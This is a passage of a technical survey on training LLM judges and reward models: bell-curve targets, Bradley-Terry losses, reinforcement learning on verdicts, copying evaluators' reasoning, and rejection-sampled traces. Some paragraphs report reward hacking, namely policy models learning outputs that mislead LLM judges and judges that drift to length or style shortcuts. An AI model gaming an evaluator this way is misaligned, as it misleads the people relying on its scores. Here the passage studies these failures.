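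*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an experiment from August 2026, tests how well a judge can learn from a bell-curve target with only a few hundred ratings. The ratings come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset about questions with no accessible right answer, in areas such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Its makers reasoned that experts who disagree about free will can still agree on whether a particular objection is good. Each item contains a text that argues for a position, a critique of it, and expert ratings of the critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including overall quality.

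One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Three experts read a critique which said that the first premise already contains an "ought". They rated it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, since a report of what someone believes is a plain fact. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, which located the hidden "ought" in the second premise. Claude Opus 4 analysed the first critique criterion by criterion and gave it 0.9.

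*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) reports 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to both *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

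The main error measure compares critiques of the same position. If the expert rates one critique 0.9 and another 0.2, a judge that reverses them gets an error of 0.7, and one that ties them gets half that. Reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of 0.02. The final figure averages these errors over the pairs for each position and then over positions. In the 2025 paper, random ratings scored 0.173 and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.080.

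That paper also found that "thinking", the extended reasoning some models do before they answer, did not typically help. In ten pairs of otherwise similar models, thinking lowered the error in six, raised it in three and made no difference in one. No difference was larger than 0.015, which is less than the uncertainty in most of the individual scores. The models without thinking still wrote out an analysis in their answers, so the comparison tests only the effect of extra reasoning. Cooper and colleagues guessed that training on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, doesn't carry over to philosophy.

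Newer models may benefit more from reasoning. In a small test for the 2026 experiment, reasoning lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.8 by almost a quarter, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. It helped Qwen 3.6-27B, which the researchers later trained, less, lowering its error from 0.1082 to 0.0997.

They left reasoning out for practical reasons. LMCA contains many ratings but few comments, and writing an exemplary piece of reasoning is much harder for an expert than rating a critique. Sampled reasoning also gives a different rating each time, so a stable score requires several compute-heavy runs. They instead asked Qwen for a single digit from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. This gives the same rating every time and needs only one step of computation.

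The training target was a bell curve around the expert's rating. The average was rejected as a target because, as Judge E illustrates, a model could predict 0.5 by splitting its probability between the two ends of the scale. The expert ratings are also uncertain, so a digit close to the expert's should be penalized much less than a distant one. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter) and left the original model unchanged.

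The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained the judge for three epochs (passes through the training data). Error on unseen critiques fell in all five splits. The trained judge closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though both Claude models reasoned before rating and had their scores averaged over three runs.

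Three epochs turned out to be too few. On one split, the researchers trained a second judge for twelve:

| Test error on one split | Before training | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run more than halved the error in English, even though it trained on 262 critiques instead of 343. The judge did much better on new examples, even though by the end it reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly, which often means that a model has memorised its examples and will do worse on new ones. The result still needs repeating on the other four splits.

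Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, the original Qwen gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the machine-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, and to 10% of equally bad human-written ones. The trained judge scored none of them that high. Perhaps it had just learned to give lower scores to the fluent, confident style of machine-written text. There may also be a selection effect, because the dataset's makers had used LLM judges to choose some of these critiques, including ones that the judges had wrongly rated highly.

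To test whether the trained judge relied on style, the researchers had it rate reworded critiques. It still outperformed the original model, so it had not just memorised wording. The results on Mandarin translations were less clear. After three epochs of training, the judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits, though the twelve-epoch results suggest that short training was at least partly the cause.

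Testing a judge on reworded critiques can't rule out every shortcut. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong, and rewording probably doesn't change a critique's length much, so a judge that had learned to favour length would still pass. Shortening strong critiques and padding weak ones would be a harder test.

### Fitting pairwise preferences

Many datasets record only which of two texts a person preferred. The usual way to learn from them is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a score $r$ and turns the difference into a probability:

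$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(y^+) - r_\theta(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the text that the person preferred and $y^-$ the other one. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y^+) - r_\theta(y^-)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. In the standard version that Lambert describes, the model writes nothing, and a small added component computes the score from the model's internal state at the end of the text.

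When a judge is trained on preferences, only the gap between the two texts' scores matters, so preferences alone can't correct a judge that scores every essay a point too high. A preference label also omits how much better the preferred text was.

The gap also determines how strongly each comparison affects training, because the update is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred text's score minus the other's. This factor is 0.05 when the judge scores the preferred text 3 points higher, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.95 when it scores the preferred text 3 points lower. By the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), updates are therefore largest for pairs that the judge ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin, although the paper describes them as largest for pairs with similar scores.

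If a judge correctly scores one essay 3 points above another but a person mislabelled the pair, that comparison has about 20 times the effect on Bradley-Terry training of a correctly labelled one with the same gap. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) also lists sensitivity to noisy data among the weaknesses of this kind of training.

Random mistakes do limited damage when there is enough data. If 10% of the labels on some clear-cut type of comparison are wrong, the loss is lowest when the judge is 90% confident, at a gap of 2.2, and it still ranks the better answer higher. Consistent mistakes do more damage. If annotators reliably prefer the longer of two equally good answers, the judge learns that longer answers are better.

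This form of the loss also assumes that a text has one fixed score, as *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) explains. But a judge that reasons first may give the same text a 2 after one reasoning trace and a 4 after another. Developers usually train such judges with reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding a matching verdict

In reinforcement learning on verdicts, the judge writes a reasoning trace and then its verdict, and only the verdict affects the reward, apart from checks on format. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters in this way. The judge reads two answers to a question, reasons, and scores each from 1 to 10. Its reward adds up four parts:

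| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the reasoning and scores are in the right places, otherwise a penalty of up to 1 |
| Winner | 2 if the scores agree with the label on which answer is better, otherwise −1.5 |
| Closeness | 1 for exactly the labelled scores; 0.6 if the winner is right and the two errors add up to at most 2 points |
| Confidence | 0.2 if the winner is right and the gap is at least as wide as the labelled gap |

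Suppose the labelled scores are 4 and 7. A judge that gives 4 and 7 receives a reward of 4.2, and one that gives 7 and 4 receives −0.5. Scores of 3 and 7 receive 3.8, while 5 and 7 receive 3.6, so the reward slightly favours exaggerating a difference over understating it. The wording of the reasoning does not affect these rewards.

Chen and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning after finding that supervised fine-tuning helped less in areas that needed more reasoning. They divided a human-labeled test set into five areas, such as office work and entertainment, and estimated the share of comparisons in each that required reasoning. For each 10-point rise in that share, the gain in F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed and mistaken verdicts, was about 4 points smaller. With only five areas, the evidence is weak ($R^2$ = 0.53), and a relationship at least this strong would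 appear by chance about one time in six.

The comparison of the trained judges is better supported because one of the two test sets had human labels, although all the training labels came from GPT-4.

| 7-billion-parameter judge | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 78.3% |

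Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by 4.7 points on the test set with human labels, but by only 1.7 points on the one with GPT-4 labels. It may have taught the judge something more general than GPT-4's scoring habits, though the two test sets also contain different questions. The much larger DeepSeek-R1, without this training, agreed with people slightly more often than the judge trained with reinforcement learning, at 78.7%.

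More detailed verdicts helped the judge agree with people. Agreement fell to 75.8% without the parts for closeness and confidence. A bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens left agreement unchanged and lowered F1 from 75.1 to 71.3.

*J1* (2025) also reports better results from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning. But *J4R* (2025) finds that judges trained by reinforcement learning still guess on difficult comparisons, and often change their choice when the two responses swap places. A reward for single verdicts does little to discourage this, because a judge that always picks the first response when unsure will still be right about half the time if the order is random. *J1* adds a reward for consistency between the two orders, and also trains a judge that scores each response separately, so the order can't affect its scores.

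### Different reasoning, same reward

The main weakness of these methods is that they give the same reward to any reasoning that reaches the same verdict. Suppose a teacher compares pairs of essays, and the better essay is longer in 80% of them. A judge that always picks the longer essay will be right on those pairs, so only the other 20% can teach it that length is the wrong criterion. If length sometimes sways the teacher too, some of the labels in that 20% will also reward picking the longer essay.

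The problem also affects judges that write no reasoning, but it is harder to see in them. The researchers who trained the judge of philosophical arguments had to reword and translate critiques to find out whether it relied on style. When a judge writes its reasons, people can at least watch how those reasons change during training.

Wang and colleagues trained a judge, rewarding it only for matching the human preference, and measured its rationale consistency before and after training. On HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, consistency fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108, a relative drop of about 16%. On creative writing, it fell from 0.2385 to 0.1677, a relative drop of about 30%.

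During training, the verdict-only judge's reward for picking the human's choice rose almost exactly as it did for a second judge that also had to match the human's reasons. By the end, though, the verdict-only judge scored about 24% lower on matching those reasons, a gap that the verdict reward did not show.

Its reasons also became vaguer. The original model mostly cited specific evidence, such as the exact location of an error. After training, it more often wrote that "the code has a logical error", without saying where, or that one response was "more detailed". One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.76% to 61.97% of its reasons. Complaints about style alone and unverifiable claims also became more common.

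DeepSeek-R1 did the matching and labelling for these figures, so the exact percentages depend on one model's judgments. Some of the fall in rationale consistency could also come from valid reasons that the annotators missed, since the measure gives no credit for those. But that would not explain why the reasons lost their supporting evidence. One-sided praise also more than tripled, which is too large a rise for a few doubtful labels to explain.

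Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge replaced laborious checks with easier cues that earned nearly the same reward, and that it often chose a winner first and then praised it. But the reward did not penalize effort, so it is unclear why the judge would abandon checks it could already make. Listing only praise for one side may lead to a clear verdict more reliably than listing points for both. The checks may also have faded simply because nothing in the reward maintained them.

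A judge with accurate verdicts but poor reasons may be good enough for ranking texts like those in its training data. Using it as a source of rewards is riskier, because the model being trained can exploit any shortcut the judge relies on. Liu and colleagues, who used labels from a larger model instead of people, found that judges trained only on scores had agreement rates close to those of other judges but led to much worse results when used as a source of rewards.

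### One label per item

Verdict training is attractive because each item needs only one label, but that label can take a long time to produce. Cooper and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate a critique when the texts were short, and the dataset's first announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, mentions ratings that took more than half an hour. At the 5-to-15-minute rate, labeling the 343 critiques in one training set would take roughly 30 to 85 hours of expert work, and the judge would be trained on almost none of the reasoning behind those labels.

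Final verdicts give the model very little information. A preference between two texts carries at most 1 bit, and a digit from 0 to 9 at most 3.3 bits. If each expert rating is rounded to a digit, all 343 together hold no more than about 1,140 bits, roughly the size of a 140-character message and far too little to teach a model philosophy. The large improvement suggests that Qwen could already tell good critiques from bad ones to some extent, and that the ratings mainly taught it to use that ability when giving a score. The researchers draw a similar conclusion. A model without that ability would probably gain much less from the same labels.

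Bad labels are also hard to catch without reasons, and even expert ratings are noisy. In one test, four to six researchers independently rated 52 critiques, then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours. On a measure that combines the criteria, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on average. Rechecking most of her ratings before the discussion cut the difference by more than a third, to 0.077. Cooper and colleagues expect the noise that remains in the full dataset to limit even an ideal judge to a correlation of about 0.85 with the human ratings.

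Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the texts or different views on how much detail a critique needs. One position compares selecting a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby. One critique of it is that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, and choosing an embryo doesn't do that. Many people find this principle plausible at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The critique therefore deserves a fairly high rating if the rater sets those objections aside and a lower one otherwise. The judge has to fit the rating in either case, though the rating alone doesn't show whether the rater counted the objections.

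## Copying the evaluator's reasoning

A sentence from the rater about those objections would have removed the ambiguity. The most direct way to use such sentences is to train the judge to imitate the evaluator, writing first the reasons and then the verdict. So far, imitating another language model's reasoning has looked more promising than imitating people's.

### Most of the loss is about wording

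For an input $x$, reasons made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and a verdict $v$, supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{copy}} = \underbrace{-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})}_{\text{reasons}} \; \underbrace{- \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_n)}_{\text{verdict}}$$

Every token counts equally in the loss, so long reasoning dominates the total. The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments wrote reasoning traces averaging 43, 200 or 982 tokens before a one-digit score. The table below uses an assumed average loss of 0.5 per reasoning token and a hypothetical judge that assigns a probability of 40% to the correct score.

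| Length of the reasons | Loss from the reasons | Loss from the verdict | Verdict's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 21.5 | 0.92 | 4.1% |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 0.92 | 0.9% |
| 982 tokens | 491 | 0.92 | 0.2% |

With the longest traces, raising the probability of the right score from 40% to 90% would lower the total loss by 0.81, which is less than the reduction from cutting the loss on the wording of the reasoning by 0.2%. A developer can correct for this by giving the reasoning a smaller weight in the loss, or by following imitation with reinforcement learning on the verdict.

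The imbalance matters less when the verdict follows from the reasons. Given the teacher's three complaints about the high-street essay, almost any judge would predict a low grade, and the hard part is finding the complaints. But the judge continues from the teacher's reasons only during training, and in use it has to continue from its own. If it starts by writing that the examples support the claims well, it will probably end with a high grade, because imitation hasn't taught it to go back and correct itself.

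### Putting the reasons in the prompt

A developer with only a few explained verdicts can put them in the prompt as examples instead of training the judge. The judge's parameters stay the same, so switching to another evaluator only requires changing the examples. However, the examples make the prompt longer for every evaluation.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tried this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One legal expert marked the passages in ten cases that seemed to support the court's finding of a violation, and two automatic techniques picked passages from the same cases. A second expert saw only the resulting 30 sets of passages and decided whether each set supported the finding and whether it was sufficient to infer a violation. Three LLM judges answered the same questions, either without examples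 or with the second expert's answers and explanations for four other cases about the same article of the human rights convention. The explanations were either the expert's own brief comments or a polished rewrite of them.

| Kappa with the expert | Sufficient? No examples | Brief comments | Polished | Supportive? No examples | Brief comments | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
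| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Agreement rose for Gemma, which had started below chance, and fell for Llama, which had started highest. With only 30 sets of passages, these results are all uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71, and 16 of the 18 intervals include zero. Every example paired an explanation with a verdict, so the experiment can't show what the explanations added.

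On sufficiency, the examples made the judges agree more with one another. Kappa between Mixtral and Gemma rose from 0.19 without examples to 0.52 with the brief comments and 0.87 with the polished ones, yet with either version each judge's kappa with the expert was only about 0.2. The judges seem to have picked up something from the examples besides the expert's standard, possibly in part a way of writing. The expert dismissed one garbled set of passages as "random words", while all three judges with polished examples objected that it lacked "sufficient information to establish" a connection to the article. However, the judges' instructions also included wording about establishing a connection, so the phrase may not have come only from the examples.

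### Where human reasons come from

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released what they believed was the first open general-purpose preference dataset with human-written reasons. They asked for three to five annotators per comparison, each of whom chose between two responses and explained the choice in free text, averaging about 100 words. The much larger follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), asked for only one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 words. Its more than 6,400 annotators needed a relevant degree to compare answers about science and work experience as programmers to compare code. The project encouraged annotators to check facts online but banned them from using language models.

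Comments and graders' notes can also serve as reasons, and when they already exist, nobody has to write new ones. A teacher who writes "no evidence for this" in a margin has given a reason. But graders write such notes for a student or for a colleague who knows the rubric, so they often leave out merits and anything that seems obvious.

HelpSteer3 has 40,476 comparisons with three retained annotations each, or about 121,000 explanations. Writing them from scratch would take roughly 2,000 hours at one minute each. The longest traces in Liu and colleagues' experiments are 982 tokens, or about 740 words, which might take a person half an hour to write. Writing a trace that long for each of their 164,000 training examples would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

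Using experts raises the cost further. Four legal experts worked through twelve pilot decisions to settle the guidelines for Namazov and colleagues' study. In a later training phase, when they also labelled each passage separately, they needed about an hour per decision. The expert work cost thousands of euros, so the main study covered only ten cases. Because of costs like these, some developers have a model reconstruct the reasoning from the label instead.

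Having to give reasons might also improve annotators' labels by making them look at the text again, but it could equally push them towards faults that are easy to put into words. The annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference explained their choices, yet the weighted kappa between them was only 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three closest annotations for each comparison and discarded comparisons with wide disagreement or no overall preference. HelpSteer3's 0.890 also comes from filtered data. Without a matching group who gave only labels, we can't tell whether the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators would have agreed even less if they hadn't had to explain their choices.

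### Human reasons against bare labels

Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 reasons to test imitation directly. They trained Llama-3.1-70B on about 6,600 comparisons to write an annotator's explanation and then the choice, and trained other versions on less of the text. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons. Its Chat-Hard category tests whether the judge can tell great answers from merely good ones, and its Reasoning category covers mathematics and code.

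| What the judge learned to write | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three annotators' explanations per comparison, each followed by the choice | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| One annotator's explanation per comparison, then the choice | 86.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 |
| Only the sentence that states the choice | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only "1" or "2" | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Nothing (no training) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |

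Training on the label alone scored 1.9 points higher overall than training that included the human explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model works out for itself why one response is better, and that this is more effective than following human explanations. Another possible explanation is that the reasons run to about 100 words, so the choice contributes little to the training loss. But training only on the sentence that states the choice, which cut about three-quarters of the text, raised the score by just 0.3 points, so length alone probably isn't the problem.

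The results are more mixed when broken down by category. On Chat-Hard, which the researchers consider closest to their training data, the judge trained on full explanations beat the one trained on bare labels by 2.2 points. On mathematics and code, it trailed the label-trained judge by 6 points and did slightly worse than the untrained model. Reasons that suit everyday conversation may be wrong for checking a proof. The researchers warn that a larger dataset, or one with more structured explanations, could reverse the result.

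### A language model in place of the evaluator

Since nobody has 164,000 long reasoning traces from humans, Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, replaced the human evaluator with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights and readable reasoning. It scored responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9, and smaller judges built on the open Qwen3 models learned from those scores. Some judges learned only the scores, while others learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then its score, and then trained further with reinforcement learning on the score. The reinforcement learning mostly taught them to finish their answers properly, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

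The researchers first measured the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 new examples, using Krippendorff's alpha. They then used the judges' rewards to train three small models to answer users' requests, and had gpt-oss-120b score the models' answers during training.

| Judge | What it learned from | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the models it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Scores | 0.878 | Rose, then collapsed |
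| 14B, with a rubric for each request | Scores | 0.897 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasons before scoring | Scores, by reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B | Short reasoning (about 43 tokens) and scores | 0.799 | Poor, with the worst declines among the judges that copied reasoning |
| 8B | Medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) and scores | 0.860 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
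| 4B | Long reasoning and scores | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B | Long reasoning (about 982 tokens) and scores | 0.893 | Kept rising |

Nearly all the models eventually got close to full marks from the judge that trained them. But when that judge had learned only scores, the marks gpt-oss-120b gave the same models eventually fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With 4B and 8B judges that had copied long reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's marks kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. With a 1.7B judge that had copied reasoning, the marks still fell, but less severely. A smaller experiment with pairwise judges showed the same contrast between judges that had copied reasoning and those that hadn't.

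Liu and colleagues concluded that access to the reference judge's reasoning was essential, mainly because the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone failed. Those judges also reasoned before scoring, but had only their own reasoning to build on. Low agreement on verdicts doesn't explain the failure, because the 8B judge trained this way agreed with gpt-oss-120b as closely as the 4B judge that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Knowing the criteria was not enough either. A 14B judge given a rubric from gpt-oss-120b for each request had the highest agreement in the table, but the models trained with it still declined.

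"Essential" is a strong word for a result from one reference judge and one family of smaller judges. The judges that copied reasoning also had an extra stage of training, which may explain part of their advantage. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the 738 test examples resembled the training data, whereas a model in training produces increasingly unusual answers. A judge that has learned only scores can rely on cues that work for ordinary answers. Copying the reasoning probably keeps a judge closer to the reference judge when the answers change.

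However, the models that earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b had learned to write outputs that mislead LLM judges, including the judge of a popular benchmark, so those marks didn't show that the answers were good. The experiment therefore shows that copying a source's reasoning can make a judge reward what the source rewards, even when the source is wrong.

### From a stand-in to a person

The experiment uses gpt-oss-120b in place of a human evaluator because no person could score the answers of dozens of models throughout training, or write out a full reasoning trace for every score. Using it as both teacher and final examiner also let the researchers vary the reasoning while keeping the evaluator the same.

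It is unclear whether human reasons would have the same effect. gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning before its score, though the reasoning may not determine the score. A person usually thinks silently, decides and then writes a sentence or two. HelpSteer3's explanations run to 10 to 50 words, about the length of gpt-oss-120b's short traces, which gave the lowest agreement in the table. The comparison may be unfair to people, since two human sentences can summarise a long examination, while a model's short trace may be all the reasoning it wrote. But a summary is harder to learn from if the judge can't reconstruct the steps behind it.

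The teacher and its pupils were both language models, so the pupils could probably carry out the steps they copied. But a person's reasons may rest on years in a classroom or on looking something up. People would also disagree with one another and would probably not be misled by the same outputs.

The two experiments on imitation conflict less than they seem to. In both, copied reasoning made little difference to a well-trained judge's agreement on ordinary test items. It had a large advantage only when Liu and colleagues used the judges as a source of rewards, and the HelpSteer2 researchers didn't use the judge that learned explanations that way.

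### Stated reasons and real ones

People can explain a choice sincerely and still leave out what influenced it. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often chose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason.

There are hints of similar gaps in the HelpSteer data. Annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses by chance, but annotators may also have favoured whichever response they read last, a reason they would not write down. Only 5.9% of the explanations mention qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, which earlier research had found to sway people's judgments. Wang and colleagues attribute this low share to their guidelines, which told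 annotators to focus on substance, but the guidelines may have changed what annotators wrote more than what they preferred.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a reward model trained on the English labels picked the better of two concise answers 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the worse answer was a longer version. The accuracy of a reward model trained on the multilingual labels fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English labels therefore probably favour length, even though the guidelines built on earlier ones that told annotators to penalize needless length. Longer English answers may also really have been better more often.

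Evaluators may also write their explanations after they have decided. In 85% of the HelpSteer2 explanations, the first sentence states the choice. The researchers moved the choice to the end for training, so the judge learned to reason towards a conclusion from explanations that had mostly started with one. Stating the choice first doesn't prove that the annotators decided before they had reasons, since people often put a considered conclusion first, and these annotators had already rated each response on qualities such as correctness.

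A reason can be valid even if the evaluator thought of it after reaching the verdict. For example, a judge can usefully learn to check whether an essay supports its claim about trade, even if that wasn't what swayed the evaluator. Leaving out the real influence can be an advantage when that influence is a bias, since developers don't want a judge that prefers whichever response comes second. The omission matters more when the aim is to predict a particular person's verdicts, because the judge then has to learn the missing influences from the verdict labels.

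### Experts with different reasons

Even experts who work from shared guidelines can differ over what counts as a reason. The legal experts in Namazov and colleagues' study wrote their guidelines together, then judged whether passages supported finding a violation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for passages from one automatic technique but only 0.53 for passages from the other. A judge trained on one expert's reasoning may therefore learn that expert's personal selection of facts rather than a standard the profession shares.

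Training on several people's reasons is a partial remedy. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, using up to three explanations per comparison instead of one raised the overall score by 2 points and the Chat-Hard score by more than 10. Some of the gain may come from more training text. If the experts apply incompatible standards, more explanations would only give the judge a mixture of those standards.

### Learning the phrase without the check

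An evaluator's explanation usually gives the result of a check but not how the evaluator made it. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include a sample explanation for a comparison of two lists of ways to increase oxygen. It includes the claim that the worse list "has incorrect facts about respiration", but not which facts are wrong or how the annotator knew. The guidelines tell annotators to search the internet when they are unsure. A judge that copies annotators' explanations learns to state the results of a search without doing one. It can lower its training loss by learning which kinds of response attract complaints about facts, and can then make such complaints about responses that contain no error.

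Researchers can record more of how annotators check a text, for example by asking them to quote the false statement and give the correct one. This takes longer to write, but it gives the judge something to compare with the text.

Another approach is to take the points from human reasons and ignore the wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to train a model that lists the points a good critique should cover. The judge then earns rewards for covering those points correctly in its own words. Across seven benchmarks, this method did better than the alternatives they tested, which included fine-tuning directly on 12,000 human critiques. However, their method had an advantage because it also used 48,000 comparisons that had only labels.

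Some points in a human critique are more worth learning than others. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to identify sound critiques by their similarity to human ones. It was right about 86% of the time when it compared only the core arguments, and 78% when it compared everything. The test had only 49 examples, but it suggests that when a judge is trained to reproduce whole critiques, part of the training goes toward minor points.

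### The evaluator's mistakes

Training a judge to copy a teacher's reasoning also passes on the teacher's errors, and can do so more directly than training on grades. If the teacher overlooks the footnote with the survey of shopkeepers and gives the essay a 2, training on that grade pushes the judge towards a score that the essay's other faults might still justify. But if the teacher also writes "Nothing supports the claim about trade" and the judge is trained to copy that sentence, it learns to state something false about the essay.

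Checking every explanation by hand would add to an already large cost, so researchers tend to filter by verdict. The HelpSteer2 researchers built their set of representative explanations by choosing one per comparison from an annotator whose preference matched the group's. Liu and colleagues kept gpt-oss-120b's shorter traces only when they led to the same decision as its long reasoning. Such filters remove many of the reasons given for rejected verdicts, but they keep any false reason that comes with an accepted verdict.

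## Keeping the reasoning that reaches the human verdict

When a dataset contains verdicts but no explanations, a developer can have a language model write the reasoning and use the human verdicts as a filter. The model writes several reasoning traces for each item, and the developer keeps those that end in the human's verdict. Researchers call this rejection sampling. For an item $x$ with human verdict $y$, the model writes traces $t_1, \dots, t_k$ that end in verdicts $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and the kept set is

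$$T(x) = \{\, t_j : v_j = y \,\}$$

The judge then learns to write a kept trace followed by the verdict, with the same loss as for copied reasoning.

Keeping only the reasoning traces that reach the human grade turns an outcome label into a process signal, in the sense that one grade determines which few hundred tokens of reasoning the judge learns to write. But the grade only filters the traces, and anything they contain about how to evaluate an essay comes from the model that wrote them.

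Other checks assess individual steps in the trace. A person can read the trace and accept or reject individual steps. A developer can also score a step automatically by having the model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the human verdict. Both methods take far more work or computation than comparing two grades.

### Selected traces on five annotation tasks

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, researchers led from the University of Michigan tested keeping only reasoning that reaches the human verdict, using ratings of short stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. For stories, summaries and translations, they discarded texts on which the raters disagreed widely and used the median rating for each remaining text. They then prompted DeepSeek-R1 with the raters' rubric to write 16 reasoning traces for each text, and kept the first trace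 whose rating matched the human one. They used these traces to train an 8-billion-parameter judge for each of eight criteria. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on the ratings alone.

| Kendall's tau with human ratings | Before training | Selected traces | Ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.177 | 0.463 | 0.329 |
| Story engagement | 0.275 | 0.048 | 0.166 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.322 | 0.283 |
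| Summary consistency | 0.141 | 0.276 | 0.193 |
| Summary fluency | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.167 |
| Translation | 0.171 | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.162 | 0.297 | 0.103 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.264 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.281 | 0.191 |

Selected traces beat ratings alone on every criterion except engagement, and they improved on the untrained model by a statistically significant margin on five of the eight criteria. Traces from gpt-oss-120b worked equally well on average (0.280). Traces from GPT-4o, which doesn't produce long reasoning before it answers, gave about half the gain (0.237).

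A judge built on a Llama model improved by a similar amount, from 0.151 to 0.216, but its tau fell slightly on both story criteria, including story complexity, where a different starting model had produced the largest gain in the table. All these judges scored lower than much larger models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and two others averaged 0.316 with the original rubrics and no training, and scored higher with rubrics rewritten from the selected traces.

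The fall in tau on engagement is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that the data contained too few good examples of engagement, but the complexity ratings come from the same collection of stories and pool of raters, and complexity improved the most. The other measures on engagement improved even as tau fell, with mean squared error dropping from 1.94 to 1.36 and the intraclass correlation rising from 0.289 to 0.364. The judge seems to have learned roughly which ratings to give without learning which stories deserved the higher ones, although the rise in intraclass correlation fits that explanation poorly too.

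One of the paper's examples suggests another possible cause. A trace about engagement rates a story 2 out of 5, mainly because its scenes jump about and its imagery "lacks coherence". Coherence is a separate criterion in this dataset, so the trace reached the human rating largely by evaluating the wrong criterion, which the filter could not detect. If many of the kept traces did this, the judge would have learned to rate coherence when asked to rate engagement. A single example can't show that they did, but someone could check by comparing the trained judge's engagement ratings with the human coherence ratings.

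### Hard items drop out

If the model reaches the human verdict on an item with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ traces matches is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

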